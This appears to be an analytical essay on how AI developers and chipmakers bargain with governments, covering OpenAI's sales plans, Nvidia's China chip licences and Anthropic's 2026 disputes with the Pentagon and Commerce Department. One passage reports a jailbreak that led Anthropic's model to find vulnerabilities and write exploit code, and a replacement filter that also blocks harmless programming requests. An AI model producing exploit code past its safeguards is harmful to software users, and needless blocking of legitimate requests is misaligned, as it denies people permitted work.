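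The order of the offers also affects revenue. Chan (2025) worked out the best order for a large class of such games in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*. Suppose access only protects a state from rivals that have it, and one state's access would harm each of the others by 8, another's by 5 and another's by 2. If the seller starts with the most feared state, it can charge 0, 8 and 13, for a total of 21. In the opposite order it can charge only 0, 2 and 7, for a total of 9. The seller therefore earns the most by giving access first, for free, to the state the others fear most.

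This bears on Hedley's objection about Putin and on OpenAI's defence that it had talked of giving the technology away. Giving it to every country would have raised no money, but giving it to one feared country first could have let OpenAI sell it to that country's rivals at a large profit. Nobody can tell whether the idea was generous without knowing who was to receive what, and when.

### How governments could fight back

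The 19.5 depends on several assumptions that might not hold with three great powers. One is that the offers are public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide and conquer can work, under some conditions, when buyers see one another's offers. It cannot work when each buyer sees only its own offer and, if that offer surprises it, still assumes that the others got the offers it expected them to get. An AI developer would therefore have to let B know that A had signed. Governments that want to keep their military abilities secret might not allow that, although their rivals' spies might find out anyway.

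The prices also depend on states being unable to haggle. Once A and B have signed, if C and the developer don't reach a deal, the developer gets nothing from C and C loses 10. If they split the gain from a deal equally, C would pay 5 instead of 10.

Talking to each other helps the countries less when the developer makes separate offers than when it sets a common price, because A gains by accepting its offer even if B and C keep their word. B and C could pay A to refuse, but the developer can expect up to 16.5 from them once A has signed, and it could offer A most of that money. B and C would be willing to pay about the same amount to avoid the sale, so the outcome depends largely on who can commit first, as with the buyers' bloc in the Ukraine example.

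Retaliation is more effective. Suppose every state without access punishes every state that has it, and each punishment lowers the buyer's payoff by r. A's advantage over each excluded state falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − r, and the seller's total revenue falls to 19.5 − 3r. At an r of 6.5, the scheme earns nothing, because the seller has to pay A 10 to accept, gets nothing from B, and gets 10 from C. But a state that punishes a great power suffers large losses itself, and a state that expects to buy later has little reason to start.

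If A is the home state, it can ban sales to B and C. Access is then worth only 3 to A, which is the advantage it gains over two states without access. If A and the developer split that equally, the developer gets 1.5. OpenAI was in San Francisco, so the American government could have stopped a sale to Russia or China. A bidding war that included both countries would have worked only if the American government had allowed it or had found out too late to stop it.

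### Staff who could leave

OpenAI's employees stopped the plan, so no government had to. Hedley believed that Altman always worried more about losing staff than about the risk that the plan would cause a war between great powers.

Employees who stopped believing in OpenAI's mission could leave and earn more elsewhere. OpenAI had recruited them partly by promising to be a safer and more public-spirited laboratory than Google, and many had taken large pay cuts. Google had offered Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading researchers, $6 million a year, Marantz told WNYC Studios.

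In an invented example, the staff could earn 30 elsewhere but accept 20 from the laboratory because its mission is worth 15 to them, which leaves them 5 better off than if they left. If a plan to sell to rival powers destroys the value of the mission, the laboratory has to pay them 10 more to stay. It would still keep 9.5 of the 19.5 it made from the divide-and-conquer scheme, but it would lose money on the plan if it charged everyone just under 3.

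Higher pay would not have kept employees who thought the plan could start a war. OpenAI also had very little besides its researchers in 2017, so losing even a few important ones would have left it with less to offer any government. Several employees therefore had influence over the plan that a much larger group might not have at a company with finished models, computers and paying customers.

A developer can also keep staff with promises. In 2023 OpenAI announced that a new team working on the safety of very powerful AI would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent. Such promises can temporarily weaken employees' leverage, because people who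 might have left wait to see whether the company will keep its word.

Employees are therefore an unreliable check. To stop a plan, they have to learn about it in time and have a better employer to move to. If every large developer sold to governments on similar terms, moving to a competitor would not help. Employees who own shares would also lose money by blocking a profitable sale.

### OpenAI for Countries

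In May 2025 OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme that also asks governments for money but on very different terms. OpenAI offered to help countries build data centres on their own soil and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. Partner countries would help pay for these projects and also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres. OpenAI said it would coordinate the work with the US government and hoped to begin with ten projects.

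The programme presents American AI as a democratic alternative to AI from authoritarian states, so China and Russia are not intended customers. Participating countries buy a service and some local computing capacity, and OpenAI does not ask them to outbid their enemies. But it negotiates with each government separately, and a country may feel more pressure to sign if its neighbour has signed.

The largest test is in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer was only one of the parties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus under an agreement between the two governments. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion.

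The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for advanced American chips and other technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI got a customer and money for its infrastructure, but it could not have offered this deal alone, because the US government could withhold the chips. In the 2017 plan, by contrast, OpenAI hoped to keep all the gains from the governments' rivalry.

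Aschenbrenner doubted that the United States needed to make such deals. He told Patel in 2024 that the UAE had money but no leading AI laboratory, and that American export controls already limited its supply of chips. He was suspicious of the argument that Gulf states would turn to China if America refused them, partly because it reminded him of the bidding war he had heard about. Cutting its ties with China was a valuable concession by the UAE if Chinese technology was good enough for most of what it wanted. If that technology was a poor substitute, the UAE gave up little, and Washington could have asked for more or offered less. The UAE's willingness to cut those ties suggests that it thought American technology was clearly better, but does not show how much better.

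Each side is also placing assets in the other's country. The computers will be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could seize them, much as Iran seized the refinery on its soil. But the UAE would then lose its supply of new chips and models, and its investments in American data centres would be at risk. The arrangement could therefore be self-enforcing as long as the UAE expects the next generation of technology to be worth more than the machines it already has.

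### The campus in late 2026

The danger so far has come from a third country. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in early 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that houses American troops. Iran was retaliating for the air strikes, so the attacks and the threat are poor evidence that it feared the AI itself, but they show how vulnerable such a project is to a rival outside the deal.

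In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters, according to The Straits Times, that the UAE was revising its plans. The project would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of one campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and facilities inside mountains for military and other sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and two of the six people expected the first phase to go ahead with some extra protection.

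Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by early December. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the facility was entering commissioning, which left little time to meet its target of entering service in 2026.

OpenAI's dealings with Abu Dhabi have spread beyond data centres. At the start of November, Altman signed four agreements there, on matters ranging from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state-owned fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

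That round would cover 40 to 60 per cent of the $50 billion that Brockman said OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. Washington could also own part of OpenAI under an equity offer from the company. A government that owns part of a developer shares in its profits, so it has less reason to push for lower prices. It may also get a say in who else can buy, because a developer that needs to raise money every year would find it hard to ignore an investor who objected to a sale to a rival.

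## Nvidia's chip sales to China: two governments and one seller

Many of the chips that Washington could withhold from the UAE come from Nvidia, a Californian company whose processors train and run many of the leading AI models. Nvidia also wants to sell to China, but the US and Chinese governments can each block those sales. Since October 2022 Washington has decided which AI chips Nvidia may export to China, and since 2025 Beijing has increasingly decided which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. Washington also began asking for a share of the proceeds. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the chips it was licensed to sell, although it had sold far fewer than Washington had approved.

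### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it expected to refuse most applications. The rule covered chips that reached thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold the modified version in China as the A800, then did the same with its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train a model that came close to the best American ones in late 2024.

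In October 2023 the department closed this route by replacing the connection test with limits on a chip's computing power, both in total and relative to its size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power but more memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. Because the limits were public, Nvidia knew exactly how much performance it could keep.

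On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

### A share for Washington

The US government reversed itself that summer, and in August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025).

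By then Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, and the country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the chip. Fortune also reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's November earnings call, the reasons were geopolitics and growing competition in China.

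In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Huang described the bargaining to members of Congress a year later, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Trump asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds and Huang suggested 15. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said, which suggests that Trump set the final share himself.

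Nvidia could easily afford to accept. It reported a gross margin of about 75 per cent across all products in late 2026. If H200s sold in China earned the same margin, $100 of revenue would bring $75 of gross profit. A 25 per cent share of revenue would take a third of that profit, and the 50 per cent Trump first demanded would have taken two-thirds. Even then, selling the chips would have been better than leaving them in a warehouse, though it might not have been better than using the same factory capacity to make chips for customers elsewhere, who were buying all that Nvidia could supply.

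Washington collects its share of H200 sales as a 25 per cent import tariff. A Taiwanese company makes the chips, and Nvidia owes the tariff when they enter the United States for a required inspection on their way to China.

### What Nvidia sold

In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would review H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Both figures include AMD chips, and nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia H200s.

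The released U.S. records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 China was letting H200s in case by case and required companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington would let a Chinese company buy up to 100,000, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

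| Nvidia's quarter ending | Chips | Sales to China | Washington's share at the agreed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | None agreed |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | About $7.5 million |
| July 2026 | H200 | Less than $0.9 billion | Less than $225 million |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | About $600 million |

The last column shows estimates, not recorded payments, because there was no published rule for the 15 per cent share and a tariff depends on the value the importer declares. The July 2026 figure comes from Kress's statement that H200 sales to China were under 1 per cent of data centre revenue, which was $89 billion. The $2.4 billion figure is from Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 chips, about a seventh of the H200s that Washington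 had approved by May.

Kress announced the halt on 17 November 2026 without explaining it. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The company may have had several reasons: China was admitting few chips, the sales were only 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and selling to China had become politically dangerous in Washington. According to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), Huang had resigned on 12 November, and reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy had increased pressure for a tougher policy.

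The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. It said it had heard from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). A home state that controls a company's licences can thus also influence who runs it.

### Two governments bidding for one decision

In this case of common agency, the two governments are the principals and Nvidia is the agent they both try to influence. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston modelled such situations in 1986. Each principal says what it will pay for each action the agent might take, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total offer after subtracting its own costs.

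In a hypothetical example, China values a sale at 70, the United States values preventing it at 40, and the firm has no costs. If payment is the only tool either government has, Washington will offer the firm up to 40 not to sell. China has to offer slightly more, so the sale happens and the firm receives about 40. China ends up about 30 better off, while the United States spends nothing but is 40 worse off because of the sale.

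All of the firm's income results from American opposition to the sale. In this model, the governments make the offers and the firm accepts anything above its costs, so without a rival bidder China could have bought the chips for almost nothing. A home state that tries to prevent a sale with money alone may only make the sale more profitable.

Other prices are possible. Washington could offer 60 if it was sure that China would outbid it, and China would then have to pay 60. Bernheim and Whinston set such bluffs aside by focusing on what they called truthful offers. The difference between a principal's truthful offers for two outcomes equals the difference in their value to that principal, except that no offer can be less than zero. Bernheim and Whinston showed that the agent then chooses the outcome with the highest total value for all parties, including itself. In the example, that is the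 sale, because 70 is more than 40. If the harm to the United States were 90, Washington would win by paying the firm about 70 not to sell.

### Paying for permission

Washington can forbid the sale, so it does not have to bid. If it does forbid it, the firm loses the 40 it would have earned, and China loses its gain of 30. But the sale is worth 30 more to China than it costs the United States, so all three can gain if Washington sells its permission. If they share the 30 equally, China pays 60, Washington receives 50 and the firm keeps 10.

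| Arrangement | China pays | Washington receives | Firm keeps | Washington's result after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments can only pay | 40 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| Washington forbids the sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Washington sells permission and all three gain equally | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Washington takes 25 per cent of a price of 60 | 60 | 15 | 45 | −25 |

At a price of 60, Washington needs two-thirds of the revenue to cover the harm. If a government accepts 25 per cent, we cannot tell why from the percentage alone. It may believe that the harm is below 15, expect something else from the sale, such as Chinese concessions on trade, or care more about the revenue than about the harm.

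The model treats each government as a single party, but neither acted as one. Trump negotiated the price, the Commerce Department issued the licences, and a congressional committee published them to criticise the policy. Nvidia could satisfy the president and still face an investigation by Congress. Chinese companies wanted many more chips than Beijing let in.

Washington's price may not be final either. Huang said Nvidia would also pay 25 per cent on sales of its newer Blackwell chips if the government allowed them and asked for that share. Cameron reports that in the same week Trump said he had considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. A government that can withdraw permission at any time can also ask for more, as oil-producing states did after companies had drilled their wells.

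### What the share does about the security harm

The United States restricted these chips because China could use them to improve its military and its AI models. Nvidia paying a quarter of a chip's price to the US Treasury doesn't make the chip less useful for those purposes. The government could use the money to counter the harm, but $600 million is less than a thousandth of annual US defence spending.

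A revenue share can reduce the harm if it raises the price and Chinese companies buy fewer chips. If Nvidia pays it out of its profits, the number of chips sold stays the same. Even a higher price would not necessarily keep chips from the most dangerous buyers. Suppose a shopping website and a weapons laboratory would each pay 60 for a chip, and the sale to the website would do 5 of harm to the United States while the sale to the laboratory would do 80. A 25 per cent share raises 15 from each sale, so the United States collects 30 and suffers harm of 85. A fee equal to the harm would allow the first sale and stop the second. But to set that fee, officials would have to know what each buyer intended to do with the chip, and then they could just refuse the laboratory a licence.

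Any protection therefore has to come from the licence conditions, and critics doubt that Washington applied them strictly. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, about 31 per cent of the total, although all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. AsiaOne reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its rule imposes significant extra security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

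The share also gives the government a reason to approve more sales. The revenue arrives at once and is easy to count, while the harm is uncertain and may appear only years later, under another president.

### The case for selling

The best argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on an American supplier. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for its software, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Chinese chipmakers then earn less and learn less from their customers, and Washington can still cut off the supply later. Huang made a similar case on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2026, saying that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The H200 was also no longer Nvidia's best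 product, since by November 2026 the company was shipping chips two generations newer.

This argument works only if China buys enough chips to become dependent on them, and Beijing has been careful not to. It can admit a few thousand chips where its own are inadequate and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese makers. The sales that matter most to China then harm the United States without making China very dependent.

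Opponents also object to putting a price on a security rule. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Opponents argue that a payment does not make dangerous chips safe, and that Nvidia should not have to pay to sell safe ones. This is slightly too simple, because a harmful sale can still be worth making at a high enough price, though 25 per cent is high enough only if the harm is small.

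The policy may also make allies less willing to help. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, at a cost to their own companies. They have less reason to keep those restrictions if the United States profits from its own sales to China. CoCom had a similar problem, as its members lost orders to one another.

### The legal objections

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported goods because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A 15 per cent share of export revenue looks open to the same objection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia could not sell without a licence, so it had little choice but to agree to pay, which weakens any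 defence that the payment was voluntary.

The 25 per cent tariff on the H200 is easier to defend because it is formally a tax on imports. Critics can respond that it works as an export tax, because the chips enter the United States only because the government requires them to pass through on the way to China. A court might accept either argument.

A court may never have to rule on the terms. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, since it pays the money, but it depends on the government for its licences. That dependence made it accept the terms and also discourages it from challenging them. Nvidia warned investors in 2025 that any request for a share of its revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay, according to Fortune.

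### Why a better chip can still fetch a low price

A seller with the best product cannot charge the product's full value when buyers have an alternative. Suppose an Nvidia chip does work worth 100 to a Chinese company. A Chinese chip costs 30 and does work worth 60, so buying it leaves the company 30 better off. The company will therefore pay no more than 70 for the Nvidia chip. If the Chinese chip improves and does work worth 80, that limit falls to 50, even though Nvidia's chip is still better.

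Fear of dependence lowers the price further. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will cut off the supply, and the buyer would then have to spend 50 on moving its software to other chips, the risk costs the buyer 15 on average. Beijing may also consider the harm to China's own chipmakers, which lose a customer with every Nvidia sale.

| What the buyer's side takes into account | Most it will pay |
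|---|---|
| Only the work the Nvidia chip does | 100 |
| The Chinese chip as an alternative | 70 |
| A 30 per cent chance of a cut-off that would cost 50 | 55 |
| A loss of 20 to China's chip industry | 35 |

The company would still pay 55, but its government will not let it pay more than 35. If the harm to the United States is 40, no price can satisfy both governments, so the sale does not happen. This may be one reason China admitted so few chips although the companies sought licences for 3.4 million. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they limit how many good chips China can make for itself.

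Nvidia cannot remove the risk of a cut-off, because the risk comes from Washington. Between April and August 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 and then allowed them again for a fee. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Beijing wanted Chinese companies to keep their chips abroad, and the rule probably made that less attractive. Each change gives Chinese buyers another reason to buy a domestic chip that is worse but more certain to stay available. Each change also reduces the revenue of which Washington takes 25 per cent.

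Huang told Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. In Nvidia's best quarter under the H200 licences, its annualised sales there were less than $10 billion. The gap between market size and actual sales could be even larger for a developer that sells AI models over a network, since its government can end the service overnight and foreign customers may be able to switch to a Chinese model.

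## Anthropic and the US government in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had two disputes with the US government in 2026. In February it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government banned its products. In June the Commerce Department barred it from providing its two best models to foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide for more than two weeks. The government acted as a customer in the first dispute and as a licensing authority in the second, and took no share of the company in either.

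### The dispute over permitted uses

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the contract talks. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and could not technically block a prohibited use.

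In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

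Amodei gave his reasons for refusing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He also called Hegseth's threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

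The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language would have let officials disregard the safeguards at will. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first such designation of an American company.

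Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company for an exception to either restriction. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

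Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. She thought Michael's email and the government's later interest in Anthropic's Mythos model were inconsistent with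 a real fear of sabotage. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors having unrelated dealings with Anthropic, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in this case is broader. The majority held that it covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the government needs, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but it shaped the behaviour of every new version, and the judges did not expect the military to use old versions for ever. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing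 a contract term, not for its public support of AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive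 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so the company could afford to lose a contract worth at most $200 million. But it gave the appeals court evidence that the supply-risk label could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Its lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with Claude could simply choose not to buy it (Bloomberg, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

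In an invented example, a contract is worth 10 to a developer, but accepting a term it objects to would cost it 30, perhaps because staff would resign. Accepting would therefore leave it 20 worse off. A label would cost it 40 in business with other customers.

| What happens if the developer refuses | Result of refusing | Result of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government buys elsewhere | 0 | −20 | Refuse |
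| The government applies the label and no court intervenes | −40 | −20 | Accept |
| A court has a 60 per cent chance of removing the label before it does any damage | −16 | −20 | Refuse |
| The court has the same chance but acts after half the damage is done | −28 | −20 | Accept |

A developer that expects to win in court may still give in if the court is slow. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. It described the risk to Anthropic as "relatively contained" financial harm and was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war.

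Anthropic refused anyway. Amodei said the company could not agree "in good conscience". In the example, that would mean that accepting cost Anthropic much more than 30.

Anthropic had little to withhold in return. It could refuse to supply new models, but it couldn't switch off the ones the Pentagon already had, and Amodei had promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier. Its competitors OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon was dealing with AI companies separately, as Libya had dealt with oil companies, and each agreement made it less dependent on Anthropic, which still refused.

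The government still wanted Anthropic's technology, and a new model, Mythos, gave the company something to offer that the government did not yet have. Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Anthropic briefed several agencies on it, and Amodei talked with White House officials about working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

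### The June export order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both versions, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

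The order cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

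Anthropic replied that other models could do everything the jailbreak revealed. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such narrow flaws, almost all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

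Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge how serious the government's concern was. Kahn reports that some people saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. The government said it issued the order because of the jailbreak, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. According to DW, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

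On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

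Anthropic published four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before release.
- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research and testing.
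- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which inconveniences ordinary customers.

It isn't clear how much of this the order achieved. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years. None of the commitments removed the two restrictions that had started the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic didn't announce any government promise to refrain from issuing another order. The commitments are close to self-enforcing on Anthropic's side, because the Commerce Department can bring back the controls if the company breaks them, but Anthropic has no comparable way to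 hold the government to the settlement.

### How the shutdown spread the cost

The order to block foreign access also cut off Americans because, as Stanciuc explained in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), selective enforcement was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies could lose service even if all the staff involved were American, because their own products might rely on Fable 5.

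A shutdown for everyone increases both the government's and the developer's losses from an order. Whether it helps the developer in negotiations depends on whose losses rise more. In the invented example below, the two sides settle by Nash's rule from the first section, and the developer makes concessions to get the order lifted.

| Effect of the order | Developer's loss | Home state's loss | Value of the developer's concessions |
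|---|---|---|---|
| Only foreigners lose access | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Everyone loses access | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone loses access and Americans depend heavily on the model | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The concessions are worth half the difference between the two losses. In the second row, the home state loses four more than before, but the developer loses six more, so the developer has to concede more. The shutdown helps the developer only in the last row, where the home state's loss rises by seven.

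The harm to Americans in June was limited because they could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models. Anthropic lost access to every customer for its two newest products while it was preparing to go public. The second row may therefore be more accurate, although neither side has published its losses.

Checking customers' nationality would let Anthropic keep serving Americans under a similar order. The order would then have fewer drawbacks for Washington, which might issue one more readily. The shutdown showed foreign governments the risk of relying on a service that Washington can suspend.

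### Between buying and seizing

A government that wants more than a company will sell can use several kinds of pressure before it takes the company over.

| Method | What the government gains | What the owners keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The uses that both sides accept | The right to refuse | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement |
| Licences | A veto over who may buy | The company and its permitted sales | The June export order |
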